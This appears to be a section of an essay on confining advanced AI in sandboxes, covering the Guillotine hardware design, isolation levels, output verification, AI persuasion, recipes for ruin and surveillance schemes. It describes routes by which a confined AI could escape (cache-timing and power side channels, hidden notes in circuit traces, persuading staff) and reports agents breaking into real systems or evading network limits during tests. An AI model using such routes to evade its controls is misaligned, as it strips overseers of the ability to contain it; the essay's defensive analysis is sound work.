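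When people run the experiments, they can refuse a request they don't understand. If robots carry out requests automatically, that protection disappears, and the AI can affect the physical world however secure its computer is. Requiring a person to approve each batch would restore some protection but slow the work. Even then, a biologist looking at 211 unfamiliar sequences may have no better way to learn what they do than to make them.

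## What still has to be controlled in the physical world

When people run experiments for a confined AI, they decide which of its requests reach the physical world. They need similar control over the machine that runs the sandbox and over what happens to the AI's answers. They also have to deal with unconfined AIs.

### The machine that runs the sandbox

The host enforces every limit on a confined AI, so anyone who controls the host can remove those limits. A technician can plug in a network cable or replace a chip, and no software in the sandbox can stop that. The operators therefore have to guard the building, the power supply, the cables and the staff.

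*Guillotine* describes in detail a design for confining a fully trained AI that people are already using and that may study its own sandbox in order to escape. The design combines special chips, supervising software, physical fail-safes and laws.

The special chips mainly prevent side channels. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and the program it supervises share the same circuits and leave traces in them. For example, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the program's data becomes slower to read, the program can infer that the hypervisor has just replaced that data in the cache. By timing many such reads, it can gradually work out what the hypervisor is doing.

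To prevent this, the AI and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores with separate memories, and no wire connects the AI's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the AI's cores, read or change their contents, run them one instruction at a time, or cut their power. It can also erase the traces a program leaves in the circuits, since an AI might use them to hide notes to itself.

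The AI can't operate any device directly. To use the network, a disk or even a GPU, it writes a request in a shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor inspects the request, carries it out if it is reasonable and returns the result. The chips limit how often the AI can signal, so it can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests. The designers accept that their system makes an AI more expensive to run, but they don't estimate by how much.

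The hypervisor locks the memory that holds the AI's program so that the AI cannot improve itself by adding new machine code. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a universal machine can run a program stored as ordinary data. If the AI can write instructions for itself as text and then follow them, it can change its behaviour without adding any machine code.

Separate cores also don't block signals sent through radio noise or the power supply. To block these signals, the operators would need a shielded room and a filtered power supply, and would have to control what equipment people brought near the machine.

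### Switches, votes and inspections

*Guillotine* gives the operators six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It runs normally and uses devices through the hypervisor |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of what it does |
| Severed | It loses all its devices, but its cores stay on so that people can examine them |
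| Offline | The power goes off, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people have to replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can increase it, but reducing it takes five. If the AI persuaded four of them to help it, those four could not loosen its restrictions, and the other three could still shut it down. The rule also lets three administrators destroy the data centre against the wishes of the other four. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor stop exchanging regular signals, the system goes offline automatically.

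These measures help only if a problem is detected. The designers propose a detector but leave open how it would identify misbehaviour. They suggest that it could monitor the AI's inputs and outputs, or its internal activity. An AI that misbehaved without triggering the detector would stay at the standard level.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in test environments had broken into real organisations' computers. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got past restrictions on its network access during training. Incidents like these are a good argument for physical disconnection, which removes the risk of a misconfigured network connection.

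Guillotine's designers want a hypervisor small enough for engineers to prove correct, and they cite seL4, an operating system core that has such a proof. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann say that seL4 has withstood a full simulated attack, and that a valid security proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. But such a proof gives no protection if the chip's manufacturer has built in a hidden way to take control, perhaps on a government's orders.

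Peterson and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which engineers load an open processor design onto reprogrammable chips and randomise its layout on each one. Somebody who tampered with the blank chips would not know where the important parts would be, and any change big enough to affect most layouts would be visible under an electron microscope. The processor would be at least ten times slower than a standard chip of similar cost. If AI efficiency improves by a factor of three to six each year, a tenfold slowdown means a delay of 1.3 to 2.1 years. Peterson and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a security measure that costs even 3 per cent more is unlikely to be widely adopted.

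The owners of a Guillotine system would rely on tamper-evident hardware and regular inspections. Inspectors would also look for new equipment, because the AI might persuade a technician to install some. Guillotine's designers want the law to require such a system for the most dangerous models, with in-person audits modelled partly on those that verify nuclear weapons treaties.

### What people can check before they use an answer

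A well-guarded host computer can contain the AI, but the AI's answers are meant for use outside it. The more people can verify an answer before using it, the more safely they can use it.

| Output | What people can establish beforehand | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the one they meant |
| Program | It passes its tests, or a proof shows that it meets its specification | Whether the tests or the specification left out something important |
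| Chemical recipe | The ingredients and the intended product are not on lists of known hazards | Whether the recipe works and what the product does |

Programs can cause large financial losses even after people have checked them. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain together. It passed an initial review, but hackers exploited a known bug and withdrew about $60 million in cryptocurrency. Ethereum itself worked as designed. Peterson and colleagues say the program needed more review or, preferably, a formal proof. A proof would have helped only if the specification had ruled out that kind of withdrawal.

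The operators can run a program written by the AI in a separate sandbox, which is enough if the program only calculates. If it is meant to control a power station, they eventually have to connect it to a real one.

An AI's chemical recipe is hard to check, because someone has to make an unfamiliar product to find out whether it is toxic. The laboratory then needs rules about quantities, ventilation and disposal. If the AI had its own robot arms, the same rules would apply to them.

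A correct answer can also be dangerous. Suppose the AI finds a fast method for factoring large numbers and proves that it always works. A proof checker can confirm every step, but the method's effects depend on who uses it, and anyone who has it can break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages.

### How much text can do

In most designs, the output channel carries text. Its dangers depend partly on how much written advice helps people with physical work.

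Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

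The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group. A pooled estimate suggested that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The trial is reasonable evidence that lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025, even with good written advice. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are considerably more capable, and it did not test people who already had laboratory skills.

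Text can also change what people want to do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Peterson and colleagues doubted that an AI could talk its handlers into releasing it, and suggested that experiments before AGI arrives might help settle the question. The new results weaken their case, although someone asked for a donation has much less reason to be suspicious than a guard who has been warned about manipulation. Since guards may overestimate their resistance, requiring several people to agree, as Guillotine does, is safer than looking for one person who can't be persuaded.

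### Recipes for ruin

The people who receive an AI's answers may want to cause harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether people or machines use that power. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to help make and release a deadly virus. Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent the attack if the AI answered.

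In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare build a device that destroys the world. This separates two questions that people often confuse: whether such a recipe for ruin exists, which depends on physics and existing technology, and whether an ASI could find it, which depends on the ASI. Nielsen suspects that the answer to both is yes, but acknowledges that an ASI may fall far short of an all-knowing oracle.

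Listing known dangers can't settle the first issue, because scientists have missed some very large ones. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had considered inert contributed to the reaction. The test shows that experts can overlook a destructive possibility in materials they already use. It is much weaker evidence that there is a cheap recipe for ending civilisation, since Castle Bravo took the resources of a superpower.

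Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on its surroundings. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide that puts out ordinary fires. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so a spark and a little added oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his example suggests that changing the surroundings can make some recipes less dangerous.

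Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that physical controls can work after information has escaped. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said in a 1974 book that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but refused to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, and Nielsen attributes this to controls on the nuclear material they would need.

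Similar controls are harder to apply in biology. Nuclear material is rare and requires large facilities, but a small laboratory may use the same equipment to make medicines or weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but this protects people only if buyers can't get the same DNA elsewhere.

Nielsen compares the problem to fire. Societies limit fire damage with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, rather than by trying to make matches that light only harmless fires. In 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. By this comparison, people would still have to protect the physical world even if AI were confined to a sandbox.

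A reader of *ASI existential risk* replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that such imperfect defences only delay the danger. An aligned ASI, whose goals fit those of people, might provide a permanent solution. But Nielsen points out that others will build ASIs for their own purposes unless the organisation with the first one becomes powerful enough to stop them. The permanent solution therefore seems to require someone or something with power over everyone else.

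### AIs that nobody has confined

A sandbox restricts only the copy of the AI inside it. If somebody steals the AI's weights, they can run them on an ordinary computer. Peterson and colleagues expect that even if the first AGI is in a perfect box, knowledge of how to build an AGI will spread quickly, and some people will release theirs.

Someone with a copy of the AI might also be able to remove its built-in safeguards. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. He concludes that a safety plan has to cover every ASI anyone ever builds, which seems to require "an all-seeing surveillance regime".

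Governments could start by controlling the chips. The largest models currently need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But if the computing needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 41 in five years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the task will take one or two. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would then miss it, so they would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips or rely on controls elsewhere.

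Guillotine includes a partial defence against unconfined machines. Its hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts, as a warning that the connection may involve a dangerous AI. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to prevent confined AIs from improving one another. Neither restriction would apply to an AI whose owner never installed Guillotine.

Peterson and colleagues would rather have many AIs that serve different people and keep one another in check. They think civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with conflicting interests. In their view, institutions such as the US Constitution have worked fairly well because they divide power and make the worst outcomes less likely, although they also slow government down.

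This balance would restrain an AI that wanted to dominate the others, because the others could resist. It would do less to stop a person with a recipe for ruin. Nielsen points out that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one, so a single attacker might do irreversible damage before a large majority of peaceful AIs could respond. The argument for dividing power is therefore strongest if defenders can detect an attack early and survive it.

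### Who would do the watching

In his early writing, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an extreme solution called the "Sysop" (short for system operator), a benevolent superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter within human reach. People could use their own share of this matter freely, but the Sysop would block any attempt to harm someone against their will.

The Sysop would in effect put the whole world, including people, in a sandbox. It would prevent most of the dangers outside an ordinary sandbox, since nobody could build a weapon or an unconfined AI without its permission. But its physical reach would be unlimited, and people could not overrule it. Anyone who wants to confine AIs because they can't be sure of an AI's goals has no reason to trust a Sysop.

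Human institutions could try something similar. Bostrom argues that a civilisation threatened by recipes for ruin would need policing that could stop almost any individual from preparing one, and global institutions that could stop states. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitoring device and officers watch the results. Nielsen sees this as an extreme solution, worth considering only if the danger is very likely and imminent, and doubts that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

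Peterson and colleagues accept that preventing attacks with engineered organisms would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, but they want to change who sees the information. They distinguish three systems:

- In top-down surveillance, a government watches everyone, which tends to lead to abuse.
- In mutual surveillance, people can also watch the government, which makes abuse harder but destroys privacy.
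- In a decentralised network, automatic monitors watch the world and one another, and reveal information to people only if it meets criteria that everyone agreed in advance.

The decentralised network applies the idea of a sandbox to the monitors. Each monitor can collect a lot of data, but it can release only what its output channel permits. An early American project, ThinThread, similarly filtered and encrypted data about individuals automatically, and investigators could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause. These good technical safeguards did not guarantee that the people in charge would keep them. The government cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections.

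False alarms would also limit how much privacy the network could protect. Suppose it monitors a million laboratories, one of which is making a weapon. If it detects 99 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent laboratories, it will almost certainly catch the dangerous one but will also expose about 1,000 others. Stricter criteria for flagging would protect more of them but increase the chance of missing the weapon.

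Cryptography might allow more targeted checks. Nielsen mentions homomorphic encryption for DNA orders, which could let a screening service compare an order with a list of hazards without reading the customer's design. This needs far less computing than running an AI under encryption, because the service only compares sequences. He also mentions physical zero-knowledge proofs for nuclear inspections, which could let inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. He thinks such methods might eventually make surveillance "provably beneficial", but says nobody yet knows how to design a whole system of this kind.

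Detection is also useless unless somebody acts on it. The network proposed by Peterson and colleagues would respond physically to attacks and malfunctioning monitors, and they acknowledge it would have an effective monopoly of force. They would make the design public and have all countries switch it on at once. But a country that could deploy the system before its rivals might be tempted to attack first, and the others might attack because they feared this. Peterson and colleagues say they have no simple answer to this.

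The decentralised network is still preferable to a Sysop or a panopticon, because it would be harder for one corrupt operator to take over. But there is little evidence that it could work. It would depend on computers far more secure than those in use today, and large illegal networks can survive extensive policing, as the international drug trade has. Targeted screening and controls on a few scarce materials would intrude much less on ordinary life but leave more gaps.

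How many of these controls a sandbox requires depends on how people use the AI inside it. If the AI only writes machine-checked proofs on a guarded computer, the sandbox replaces most physical limits on that AI. As people use more of its answers in laboratories, factories and power stations, they have to put the same kinds of limits on those places. Dangerous materials and other AIs would need controls even without the sandbox, because careless or hostile people could use them too. When people widely use a very capable AI's answers, the sandbox therefore mostly moves physical limits from the AI to its surroundings.
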